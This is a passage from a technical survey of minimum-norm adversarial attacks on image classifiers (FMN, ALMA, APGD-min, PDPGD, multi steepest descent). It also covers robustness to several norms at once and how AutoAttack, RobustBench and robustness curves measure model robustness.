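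| Dataset | Attack | Success, 100 steps | Success, 1,000 steps | Median L2, 100 steps | Median L2, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DDN | 98.5% | 99.8% | 1.86 | 1.61 |
| MNIST | FMN | 71.0% | 96.0% | 3.18 | 1.77 |
| MNIST | ALMA | 99.7% | 100% | 2.38 | 1.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | FMN | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALMA | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
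| ImageNet | DDN | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | FMN | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ALMA | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.35 |

FMN beats DDN clearly on ImageNet and slightly on CIFAR-10. It does worse on MNIST, and its success rate on a single model may be much lower than the geometric mean across models. If FMN succeeded on every image for three of the four models, a mean of 71 percent would correspond to a success rate of about 25 percent on the fourth. Rony and colleagues attribute FMN's lower success rate on MNIST under L1 to one robustly trained network, CROWN-IBP.

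The ball projection may contribute to the L2 failures. When a model's gradients keep changing direction, successive steps can cancel and leave the perturbation shorter than the radius allows. DDN avoids this by rescaling its perturbation to the full radius after every step.

FMN's advantage is larger under L1, where the older attacks took far more computation. On CIFAR-10, the elastic-net attack (EAD), a penalty method like Carlini and Wagner's, reached a median L1 perturbation size of 5.44 after about 4,300 forward passes, while FMN reached 3.64 after 100. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which repeatedly projects onto a linear approximation of the decision boundary, reached 3.78 after 2,001 forward and 10,000 backward passes. FMN also had the smallest median on ImageNet, 7.58 after 1,000 steps, though it failed on about 6 percent of the images.

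This comparison doesn't cover L-infinity, but FMN's step rule suggests it may have difficulties there. FMN normalises the gradient by its L2 length under every norm and doesn't take its sign. This is close to the clipped raw-gradient update, which usually did worse than the sign step in Yang and colleagues' tests. Step length also matters. If the gradient entries all have the same magnitude, a step of L2 length 1 moves each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6/255, and a step of length 0.01 moves each by less than 0.05/255.

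### Tuning the loss, optimiser and schedule

HO-FMN, a 2024 version of the FMN attack, lets the attacker change the loss, the optimiser that turns gradients into steps, the step-size schedule and the numerical settings of each, while the radius still follows FMN's rule. In an evaluation of 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller perturbations than a fixed configuration did, so an evaluator who relied on that configuration would have overestimated the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error.

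Tuning can help for several reasons. A different loss may avoid a vanishing gradient. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each entry by a running average of its recent magnitudes, which brings the update closer to a sign step. The schedule controls how long the attack explores before making fine adjustments. HO-FMN's gain comes from the combination of these changes, so it doesn't show which one made the difference on a particular model.

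### APGD with a changing radius

Auto-PGD sets its step size automatically and works well under L1 and L-infinity, but it searches for a misclassification within a fixed budget. An attacker can turn it into a minimum-norm attack by running it at many budgets to find the smallest one that works. Rony and colleagues did this with its targeted version under L2. On CIFAR-10, the search took more than 5,300 forward passes per image and reached a median L2 norm of 0.38, the same as ALMA after 1,000. On MNIST, it took more than 12,000 and reached a median of 2.52, compared with ALMA's 1.61. Some of these passes come from attacking several target classes, but each new budget still requires another run.

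Scionis and colleagues (2026) avoid the outer search with APGD-min, which adjusts the radius for each input separately during a single run. It keeps Auto-PGD's projected updates and takes its radius rule from FMN. The first radius comes from the linear estimate with the dual norm. When the model misclassifies the perturbed input, the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far; otherwise it grows. The rate of change decays along a cosine curve.

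Auto-PGD's step size $\eta$ depends on the budget, so APGD-min changes the two together:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t\,\frac{\varepsilon_{t+1}}{\varepsilon_t}$$

Auto-PGD begins with a step of twice the radius, so a radius of 0.5 gives a step of 1. If the radius fell to 0.2 and the step stayed at 1, the step would be five times the radius, and each new gradient would almost replace the previous direction. Scaling the step with the radius reduces it to 0.4, which preserves the ratio.

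At its checkpoints, APGD-min halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example. Ordinary Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss, which makes sense when every point within the budget is equally acceptable. But in a minimum-norm attack, a point with a slightly negative margin and a small perturbation is more useful than one far past the decision boundary.

The L1 version also keeps the sparse steps and exact projection of L1-APGD. It uses no momentum and bases its checkpoint decisions on how sparse the perturbation is. There is no L0 version.

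Changing the radius doesn't help an attack that is heading for a class that isn't the nearest. In the earlier three-class example, FMN would start towards class A, as DDN does, although class B is closer. Scionis and colleagues add targeted runs against the nine most likely wrong classes. In the example, a run aimed at B would find the shorter perturbation. They also run APGD-min and FMN from five random starting points, since a different start may lead to a different part of the boundary.

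### ALMA

All the radius methods need a projection onto a ball, but some measures of size, such as a perceptual distance computed by another neural network, have no simple formula for that projection. A penalty needs only a gradient. The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA) uses a penalty and adjusts its weight during the run, which avoids the restarts in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

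ALMA minimises the distance $D(x+\delta, x)$ plus a penalty $P(z, \rho, \mu)$. Here $z$ is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) with its sign reversed, so it is negative exactly when the model is wrong. The number $\mu$ is the penalty weight, and $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty bends. After each classification, the attack updates the weight:

$$\mu \leftarrow a\,\mu + (1-a)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

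The constant $a$ determines how much of the old weight remains. For the penalty that Rony and colleagues chose, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z} = \begin{cases} \mu + 2\mu\rho z + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 z^2 & \text{if } z \geq 0 \\ \mu/(1-\rho z)^2 & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

At the boundary, where $z=0$, the derivative equals $\mu$ and the weight does not change. Suppose $\mu = \rho = 1$ and $a = 0.9$. If the model classifies the input correctly with $z = 0.5$, the derivative is 2.125 and the weight rises to 1.11. If the model misclassifies it with $z = -0.5$, the derivative is 0.44 and the weight falls to 0.94. DDN and FMN change the radius by the same percentage whether the model is barely wrong or very wrong, but ALMA's correction depends on how far the input is from the boundary.

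The weight can also change quickly, rising by at least 20 percent per step when $z$ is at its maximum of 1. At that rate, it could cover a 65,000-fold range in about 60 steps. The best weights for Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST span a range of that size.

A standard augmented Lagrangian method nearly finishes minimising the objective before each change of weight. That is too slow for an attack of a few hundred steps, so ALMA changes the perturbation and the weight together. This makes the weight spike, and the averaging controls the spikes. On one MNIST image, the final perturbation had an L2 size of 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with $a = 0.9$.

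If the attack hasn't yet succeeded and ten more steps produce neither an error nor a 5 percent fall in $z$, it multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2. The step size stays constant until the first success, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. The attack clips the image to the box at every step but never projects onto a norm ball.

With 1,000 steps, ALMA succeeded on every image in the L1 and L2 tests, but its perturbations weren't always the smallest. On ImageNet, its median L1 perturbation was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for FMN. ALMA also depends on the size of its first step, which has to be set for each distance measure. Rony and colleagues recommend about a tenth of the expected final distance.

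They also ran ALMA with CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour differences, and LPIPS, which compares images by a network's internal features. Their baseline was a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with nine weights and up to 1,000 steps for each. Under CIEDE2000, ALMA's median distance was smaller on both CIFAR-10 (0.78 against 0.93) and ImageNet (0.63 against 1.39). Under LPIPS, the baseline did better on CIFAR-10, at 0.0047 against 0.0060. ALMA did better on ImageNet, at 0.0113 against 0.0207, although the paper's text describes the baseline as equal or better there too.

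### Primal-dual proximal gradient descent

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted combination of its size and the loss, and the other changes the weight. Their attack, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), updates both the perturbation and the weight at every step.

Its loss is $\log(1+e^m)$, which falls as the margin falls. Let $g$ be the gradient of this loss, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the price per unit of size. The perturbation update is

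$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\text{prox}_{\eta\lambda}(\delta - \eta g)\big), \qquad \text{prox}_c(v) = \arg\min_u\ c\|u\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2$$

where the clipping keeps the image inside the box. While the model is right, $\lambda$ falls and the attack can afford a larger perturbation. When the model is wrong, $\lambda$ rises. These changes are multiplicative, so the price always stays positive.

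The minimisation on the right, called a proximal step, is the same problem we used to derive the L1 projection. A projection chooses the penalty weight so that the result exactly fits a given budget, whereas PDPGD sets the weight first, and the weight then determines the size of the result. The table applies the step to $v = (0.5, -0.3, 0.1, 0)$ with $c = 0.1$.

| Norm | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
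| L1 | reduce every magnitude by $c$, stopping at zero | $(0.4, -0.2, 0, 0)$ |
| L2 | reduce the length by $c$ | $(0.415, -0.249, 0.083, 0)$ |
| L-infinity | lower the largest magnitudes by $c$ in total | $(0.4, -0.3, 0.1, 0)$ |
| L0 | erase entries with magnitudes below $\sqrt{2c}$ | $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ |

To compute the L-infinity result, the attack projects $v$ onto the L1 ball of radius $c$ and subtracts the projection from $v$. Although this step projects onto a norm ball, it doesn't enforce a budget. The printed L1 formula omits the absolute value, so it would erase every negative change.

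The proximal step lets the attack use size measures whose gradients are of little use. The L0 count has a zero gradient almost everywhere, and the L-infinity norm has a gradient only at its largest entry. Under L0, though, the sharp threshold can keep unused values at zero. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is about 0.14, so a value starting from zero needs a gradient entry above 14 to exceed it in one step. Otherwise, the attack resets the value to zero before the next step. Matyasko and Chau also tried smoother substitutes for the count, and Scionis and colleagues replaced the threshold with one of these, based on the power 2/3, to get sparser perturbations.

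For colour images, Matyasko and Chau erase the change to a pixel if its largest channel change is below $\sqrt{2c}$. The exact rule would compare the sum of the three squared channel changes with $2c$. If $2c = 0.2$, a pixel that changes by 0.3 in each channel has a sum of 0.27, so the exact rule would keep the change, but their rule erases it because 0.3 is less than $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$.

They report that their primal-dual attacks outperformed the existing attacks they tested under all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They tuned every attack for each model and dataset, so weak default settings probably don't explain the difference. They didn't compare their attacks with FMN or ALMA.

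The table compares the methods that adapt during a run. All of them also keep the image inside the box.

| Method | Norms | What it adapts | Projection onto a norm ball or sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | L2 | radius | yes, sphere |
| FMN and HO-FMN | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | radius | yes, ball |
| APGD-min | L1, L2, L-infinity | radius and step size | yes, ball |
| ALMA | L1, L2 and other differentiable distances | penalty weight | no |
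| PDPGD | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | price on size | only inside the L-infinity step |
| σ-zero | L0 | threshold for erasing small changes | no |

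## What happens when several budgets apply at once?

A threat model can combine several budgets by taking the union or the intersection of their norm balls. Under a union, a perturbation has to fit only one budget, so one that fits the L2 budget is allowed even if it exceeds the L-infinity budget. Under an intersection, the perturbation has to fit every budget.

Suppose a model has a true robust accuracy of 70 percent under L-infinity and 60 percent under L2. Under the union, an image counts as robust only if the model resists perturbations within both budgets, so accuracy lies between 30 and 60 percent, depending on how many images are vulnerable under both norms. Under the intersection, accuracy is at least 70 percent, because an image with no adversarial example in one ball has none in the overlap of the two.

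Testing only one norm can hide a serious weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten models from RobustBench, worst-case robustness across several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than L-infinity robustness. The models trained for L-infinity robustness were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

### Attacking a union

To evaluate a model against a union of budgets, we can run a separate attack for each norm and count the model as robust on an image only if every attack fails. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also used separate attacks for training in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Their "max" strategy trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on all of them. With three norms, both take about three times as much computation as training against one.

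Maini and colleagues instead combine the norms within a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). Let $s_p(g)$ be the steepest step for norm $p$ and $P_p$ the projection onto its ball. Starting from $\delta = 0$, each iteration computes one gradient $g$ and then one candidate per norm:

$$\delta_p = P_p\big(\delta + s_p(g)\big) \quad \text{for } p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}$$

The attack runs the model on all three candidates and keeps the one with the highest loss as the new $\delta$. The result always lies in at least one of the balls, but the attack can switch balls from one step to the next.

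For example, the earlier model has the margin $0.55 - 2\delta_1 - 0.5\delta_2 + 4\delta_1\delta_2$, and a lower margin means a higher loss. Suppose the attacker may use an L-infinity budget of 0.2 or an L1 budget of 0.3, with steps of size 0.1.

| Step | L-infinity candidate | Margin | L1 candidate | Margin | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ | 0.34 | $(0.1,\ 0)$ | 0.35 | L-infinity |
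| 2 | $(0.2,\ 0.2)$ | 0.21 | $(0.2,\ 0.1)$ | 0.18 | L1 |
| 3 | $(0.2,\ 0)$ | 0.15 | $(0.25,\ 0.05)$ | 0.075 | L1 |
| 4 | $(0.2,\ -0.05)$ | 0.135 | $(0.3,\ 0)$ | −0.05 | L1 |

No perturbation in the L-infinity ball fools this model. MSD starts in the wrong direction, then switches to L1 and succeeds. A separate L1 attack would have avoided the wrong start and succeeded in three steps. MSD picks the best candidate at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best final result.

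Switching also gets harder as the perturbation grows. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image has changed 31 values by 0.39 each, which uses an L1 budget of 12. Projecting that perturbation onto an L-infinity ball of 0.03 removes 92 percent of the total change, so the L-infinity candidate will probably have a much lower loss than the L1 candidate.

If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, an MSD iteration takes as long as six forward passes, three for the gradient and three to test the candidates. One iteration each of three separate attacks takes as long as nine.

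### Results of multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in six ways. They then attacked 1,000 test images with a broad set of methods, some of them gradient-free, and ran most of the attacks with ten random restarts. The last column counts only images that the network still classified correctly under every attack.

| Training | Unperturbed | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
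|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The MSD model's union accuracy is only one percentage point below its L-infinity accuracy, so nearly every image that survived the L-infinity attacks also survived the others. The L1-trained model resisted L1 PGD reasonably well, but gradient-free attacks broke it, which is a sign of gradient masking.

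On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for max and 34.9 percent for avg. Max did better than avg here, the reverse of their order on CIFAR-10. Max and avg were also sensitive to their training settings. Only 10 percent of the settings tried for max gave a model with more than 40 percent accuracy, while about 40 percent of those tried for MSD gave more than 50 percent.

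These figures are upper bounds, and the L1 results deserve the most caution because the evaluation predates L1-APGD and the exact L1 projection.

### Does robustness to one norm conflict with robustness to another?

Tramèr and Boneh prove that it does in a simple artificial task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0 \geq 0.5$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

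With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, $\eta$ is 0.02. A classifier that uses a single weak feature is right 50.8 percent of the time, while one that adds up all the weak features is right 97.7 percent of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, or 0.04, can shift the mean of every weak feature to $-y\eta$, which makes these features look like the other class. The strong feature hardly changes under this budget. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but changing the sign of the weak features' sum would take a total change of about 200.

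Now compare a +1 input after the L-infinity attack with a −1 input after the L1 attack. In both, the strong feature is +1 with probability $p_0$ and the weak features have mean $-\eta$. The two inputs have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier can be right about one only as often as it is wrong about the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 1:

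$$\frac{\text{error}_{\infty} + \text{error}_{1}}{2} \ \geq\ \frac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that always answers +1 does just as well. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a nearly identical result for L-infinity perturbations paired with small rotations and shifts.

The proof requires budgets large enough to reverse each kind of feature. With other settings of the same task, the paper shows that a nonlinear classifier can be robust to both norms. It also acknowledges that the task is much simpler than real data. Image features don't divide neatly into one strong feature and thousands of weak, independent ones, so the theorem shows that a conflict is possible but not how large it is for photographs.

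Their CIFAR-10 experiment suggests a modest conflict between an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. A model trained for L-infinity kept 71.0 percent accuracy under L-infinity attacks, and a model trained for L1 kept 66.2 percent under L1 attacks. If the budgets didn't conflict, a single model could reach 66.2 percent under the union of the two. The max strategy reached 61.1 percent and the avg strategy reached 59.4 percent. The L1-trained model also kept 53.4 percent accuracy under L-infinity attacks, which it had never trained on, so the two kinds of robustness aren't mutually exclusive at these budgets.

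Part of the remaining gap may come from the training method. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the MSD model was 2.7 points less accurate under L-infinity than the model trained for L-infinity alone, but 2.7 points more accurate under L2 than the L2-trained model. The evidence from MNIST is harder to interpret because of gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh found that L-infinity training there produces a first layer that filters out pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and an L1 or L2 perturbation can lift them past the threshold, while an L-infinity perturbation can't. Gradient-based attacks miss these L1 and L2 perturbations because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Models trained against all three norms learned the same thresholding and appeared robust until gradient-free attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50 percent.

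The conflict can also run in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model for three epochs on one attack type at a time. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which are not norm-bounded, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones.

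### Mixing budgets

An attacker might also use part of each budget, for example half the L-infinity budget and half the L1 budget. Such a perturbation may lie outside both norm balls. In a linear model, its effect is a weighted average of the effects of the two full attacks, so it can't exceed the effect of the stronger attack. Tramèr and Boneh use this argument to prove that a linear classifier robust to a union of norm balls is also robust to these mixed attacks.

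On their max-trained CIFAR-10 model, mixing L-infinity and L1 perturbations lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. They consider this consistent with the linear result, though a three-point drop is noticeable. Mixing L-infinity perturbations with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy much more, from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on the model trained for that pair. A linear argument doesn't cover this case, because a rotation moves image content.

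### Recent results for several norms

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extends *RAMP* (2024), a training method that aligns a model's scores under attacks in different norms, with a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds a curve of robust networks in weight space between a network trained for L1 and one trained for L-infinity. It then builds a model from several points on the curve, with a router that selects which version of certain layers processes each input. It uses MSD both to train the curve and as a baseline. All accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

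| Method | Dataset | Budgets: L-infinity, L2, L1 | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2O with RAMP | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 59.9% |
| S2O with RAMP | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 37.5% |
| Robust CurveMoE | CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 18.2% |
| MSD | CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 15.2% |
| Robust CurveMoE | ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2.0, 75 | 39.7% |
| MSD | ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2.0, 75 | 35.8% |

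Progress on defending against several budgets at once has been slow. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, which uses the same network architecture throughout, the max strategy from 2019 reached 56.4 percent at the smaller budgets and 35.6 percent at the larger ones. The best 2026 results are 3.5 and 1.9 points higher.

The union figure also depends heavily on which budget is hardest to resist. At the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets, the best model's union accuracy equals its L1 accuracy. At the larger ones, it is 0.1 points below its L2 accuracy, because the L2 budget is three times the usual 0.5. Robust CurveMoE's gains also call for some caution because its router switches abruptly between sets of weights, which can cause gradient masking. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

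Some published "union" figures measure something other than union accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 46.24 percent accuracy under L-infinity, 65.09 percent under L2 and 55.67 percent under "Union" for a CIFAR-10 model. The "Union" figure is the average of the other two, but a true union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, which here is 46.24 percent.

### Adding a cap to an L1 budget

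Shirian and colleagues tested how much L1 attacks depend on making large changes to a few values. They kept the L1 budget $B$ and added a cap $c$ on the change to each colour value:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \leq B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq c, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The allowed set is the intersection of an L1 ball of radius $B$, an L-infinity ball of radius $c$ and the image box. To use the full L1 budget, the attacker has to change at least $B/c$ values. With $B = 4$, that is 32 values when $c = 32/255$ and 510 when $c = 2/255$.

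The researchers ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of FMN against six ordinary models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gives 18 settings. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet, well below the reference budgets of 12 and 40. Each attack ran for 100 steps from one start, without a cap and with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each setting, the researchers picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95 percent of the attack's uncapped success. The table shows six of the settings.

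| Model | Attack | Chosen cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | Fall in median peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | L1-APGD | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | L1-APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% |
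| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | FMN | 16/255 | 76.0% | 74.0% | 78% |

In all 18 settings, the chosen cap was 32/255 or tighter, with a median of 8/255. The attacks kept a median of 97 percent of their uncapped success, while the median peak change fell by 80 percent. The tightness of the caps is a more important result than the 97 percent, because the selection rule guarantees at least 95 percent.

A linear model may explain why the cap has so little effect. If we ignore the image box, the best capped perturbation moves the values with the largest gradient entries by $c$ each until the budget runs out. Its gain is $B$ times the average of the largest $B/c$ entries. At a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the average covers the largest 64 of 3,072 entries. If those entries are of similar size, spreading the perturbation over them reduces the gain only slightly.

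The capped attacks spread their changes more widely. The researchers measured this with the effective support, $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals $s$ when $s$ values change by the same amount. Its median nearly tripled with the cap. To check that the capped attacks weren't just using less of the budget, the researchers reran the uncapped attacks at the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation. In this comparison, for L1-APGD on CIFAR-10, the cap reduced the median peak change from 0.306 to 0.063 and raised the effective support from 37 to 90.

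The comparison is imperfect because the uncapped runs used each attack's own projection, while the capped runs used the exact projection onto all three limits. SLIDE and FMN normally project onto the L1 ball and then clip to the box, so the better projection may have offset some of the success they lost to the cap.

### Projecting during the attack or clipping afterwards

Shirian and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the cap on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an L1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255. Projecting onto the joint limits at every step gave both L1-APGD and FMN success rates of about 92 percent. The easier method, running an ordinary L1 attack and clipping the finished perturbation, gave 46.7 percent for L1-APGD and 3.8 percent for FMN.

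Clipping removes part of the perturbation without replacing it. Suppose an attack changes 20 values by 0.2 each, which uses the whole budget of 4. Clipping each change to 16/255, or about 0.063, reduces the total to 1.25 and leaves 69 percent of the budget unused. An attack that enforces the cap as it runs can use the rest to change 44 other values, recomputing the gradient to choose them.

FMN probably loses more from clipping because its result lies only just past the decision boundary, which is also why rounding is more likely to undo a minimum-norm attack.

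### Caps on adversarially trained models

Results varied across four adversarially trained models. Against a model trained for L1 robustness, L1-APGD kept 97 percent of its success at a cap of 32/255. Against an MSD-trained model, both L1-APGD and SLIDE needed a looser cap of 64/255. Against two models trained for L-infinity robustness, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, L1-APGD didn't meet the 95 percent rule under any cap.

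The L-infinity result fits the geometry. If the CIFAR-10 model was trained at the usual budget of 8/255, every perturbation under a cap of 8/255 lies inside the L-infinity ball it was trained to resist. To leave that ball, an L1 attacker has to change at least one pixel value by more than 8/255.

SLIDE's result on the same ImageNet model is only weak evidence against this. SLIDE met the rule at 4/255, but even without a cap it fooled the model on only 6.0 percent of the images, compared with 20.8 percent for L1-APGD. An attack that finds so few adversarial examples is a poor guide to how many exist under each cap. Uncapped success was also low on the L1-trained and MSD-trained models, between 8 and 13 percent, so the percentages retained for those models depend on relatively few images.

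### Why a smaller set sometimes gave higher success

Against ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5 percent of images without a cap and on 78.75 percent with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed with the cap also satisfies the original L1 budget, so adding the cap can't make more images vulnerable. The uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples that the capped search found.

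The true uncapped success rate is therefore at least 78.75 percent. At 4/255, the cap chosen for that model, the success rate is 67.25 percent. That is 106 percent of the uncapped measurement but only 85 percent of the best result found, well short of the 95 percent that the rule requires.

Shirian and colleagues tested this explanation on a similar but smaller discrepancy, using 700 images and a ResNet-50. With one run of L1-APGD, the success rate was 88.7 percent without a cap and 92.7 percent with a cap of 64/255. When they kept the highest-loss result from five runs, the rates rose to 92.4 and 94.4 percent. The gap shrank from 4 points to 2, as we would expect if the uncapped attack's search had been incomplete. They didn't repeat the test on ViT-B/16, where the discrepancy was largest.

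A cap may help the search because it forces the attack to make smaller changes to more values, and a gradient predicts the effects of small changes better than those of large ones. An evaluator can use a capped attack even when the threat model has no cap. After five runs, the capped attack alone had succeeded on 18 of the 700 images and the uncapped attack alone on four. Counting both attacks raises measured success under the ordinary L1 budget from 92.4 to 95.0 percent.

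## How do smallest-distance attacks change the measurement of robustness?

Every accuracy figure for a norm or a union of norms depends on budgets chosen before the attack. A minimum-norm attack instead gives a distance for each input, and an evaluator can use those distances to calculate the accuracy at any budget.

Suppose such an attack runs on model A with five test inputs and finds errors at distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. The first distance is zero because the model already misclassifies that input. At a budget of 0.5, the attack has fooled the model on three of the five inputs, so robust accuracy is 40 percent. In general, with $n$ inputs and distances $d_i$,

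$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

Plotting $\rho$ against $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness curve. A fixed-budget attack at 0.5 gives only one point on that curve, at 40 percent. It doesn't show whether the smallest distances for the two surviving inputs are 0.51 or 5.

Now suppose that model B has distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on the same inputs.

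| Budget | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 0% |

The curves cross at 0.6, so a leaderboard would put B first at a budget of 0.5 and A first at 0.65.

The area under a curve summarises it in one number. Each input contributes a strip of height 1/5 whose width is its distance, so the area equals the mean distance. This is 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B. The two areas are almost equal, even though the models fail at very different budgets.

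The curve is only as accurate as the distances. If the attack had found 0.55 instead of 0.4 for A's third input, the curve would be 20 points too high between budgets of 0.4 and 0.55, including at 0.5. If it had found 0.45, the curve would still be correct at 0.5.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published comparisons of robust models use a fixed budget, and AutoAttack is the standard way to measure accuracy within it. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the ones before:

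1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, against nine wrong classes.
3. A targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also against nine classes.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, but AutoAttack only checks whether FAB's result fits the budget.

AutoAttack's main strength is that it needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on 49 deterministic models. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. The DDN-trained CIFAR-10 model of Rony and colleagues fell only from a reported 67.6 percent to 66.4 percent at an L2 budget of 0.5. It ranked fourth among the five L2-trained CIFAR-10 models in the test.

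Using several attacks protects against the failure of any one of them. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack on the same model, but FAB was up to 59 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and APGD with cross-entropy up to 89.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this test. They run AutoAttack themselves on every submitted model, using the same budgets within each category so that scores are comparable. They exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these features often defeat standard attacks without removing many adversarial examples. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists that figure too. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points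 after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Accuracy at a single budget can fail to distinguish between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10 percent accuracy, and uses FGSM and PGD instead. Weaker attacks spread the scores out, but some of the differences may come from attacks missing adversarial examples that exist. A robustness curve can separate these models at smaller budgets without weakening the attack.

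*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the L-infinity budget of 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise almost all of AutoAttack's images. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, so an attacker who knew about the detector might do much better.

### When a fixed budget is the better choice

If the threat model specifies a budget, the evaluator needs only one point on the curve, and a minimum-norm attack may waste effort on the rest. Suppose the budget is 8/255. If the nearest error is at 2/255, a fixed-budget attack can stop at its first success, while a minimum-norm attack keeps shrinking a perturbation that was already small enough. If the nearest error is at 20/255, the minimum-norm attack uses queries to measure a distance beyond the budget.

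The score depends on the images with errors just inside the budget. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and an image's nearest error is at 7.9/255. If a minimum-norm attack finds an error only at 8.1/255, the evaluator wrongly counts the image as robust. A fixed-budget attack can search the whole ball and accept any error inside it.

A fixed-budget attack can also produce a curve, but it has to run again at each budget. Minimum-norm attacks are more useful when no particular budget is well justified, or when the purpose is to compare models across a range of budgets.

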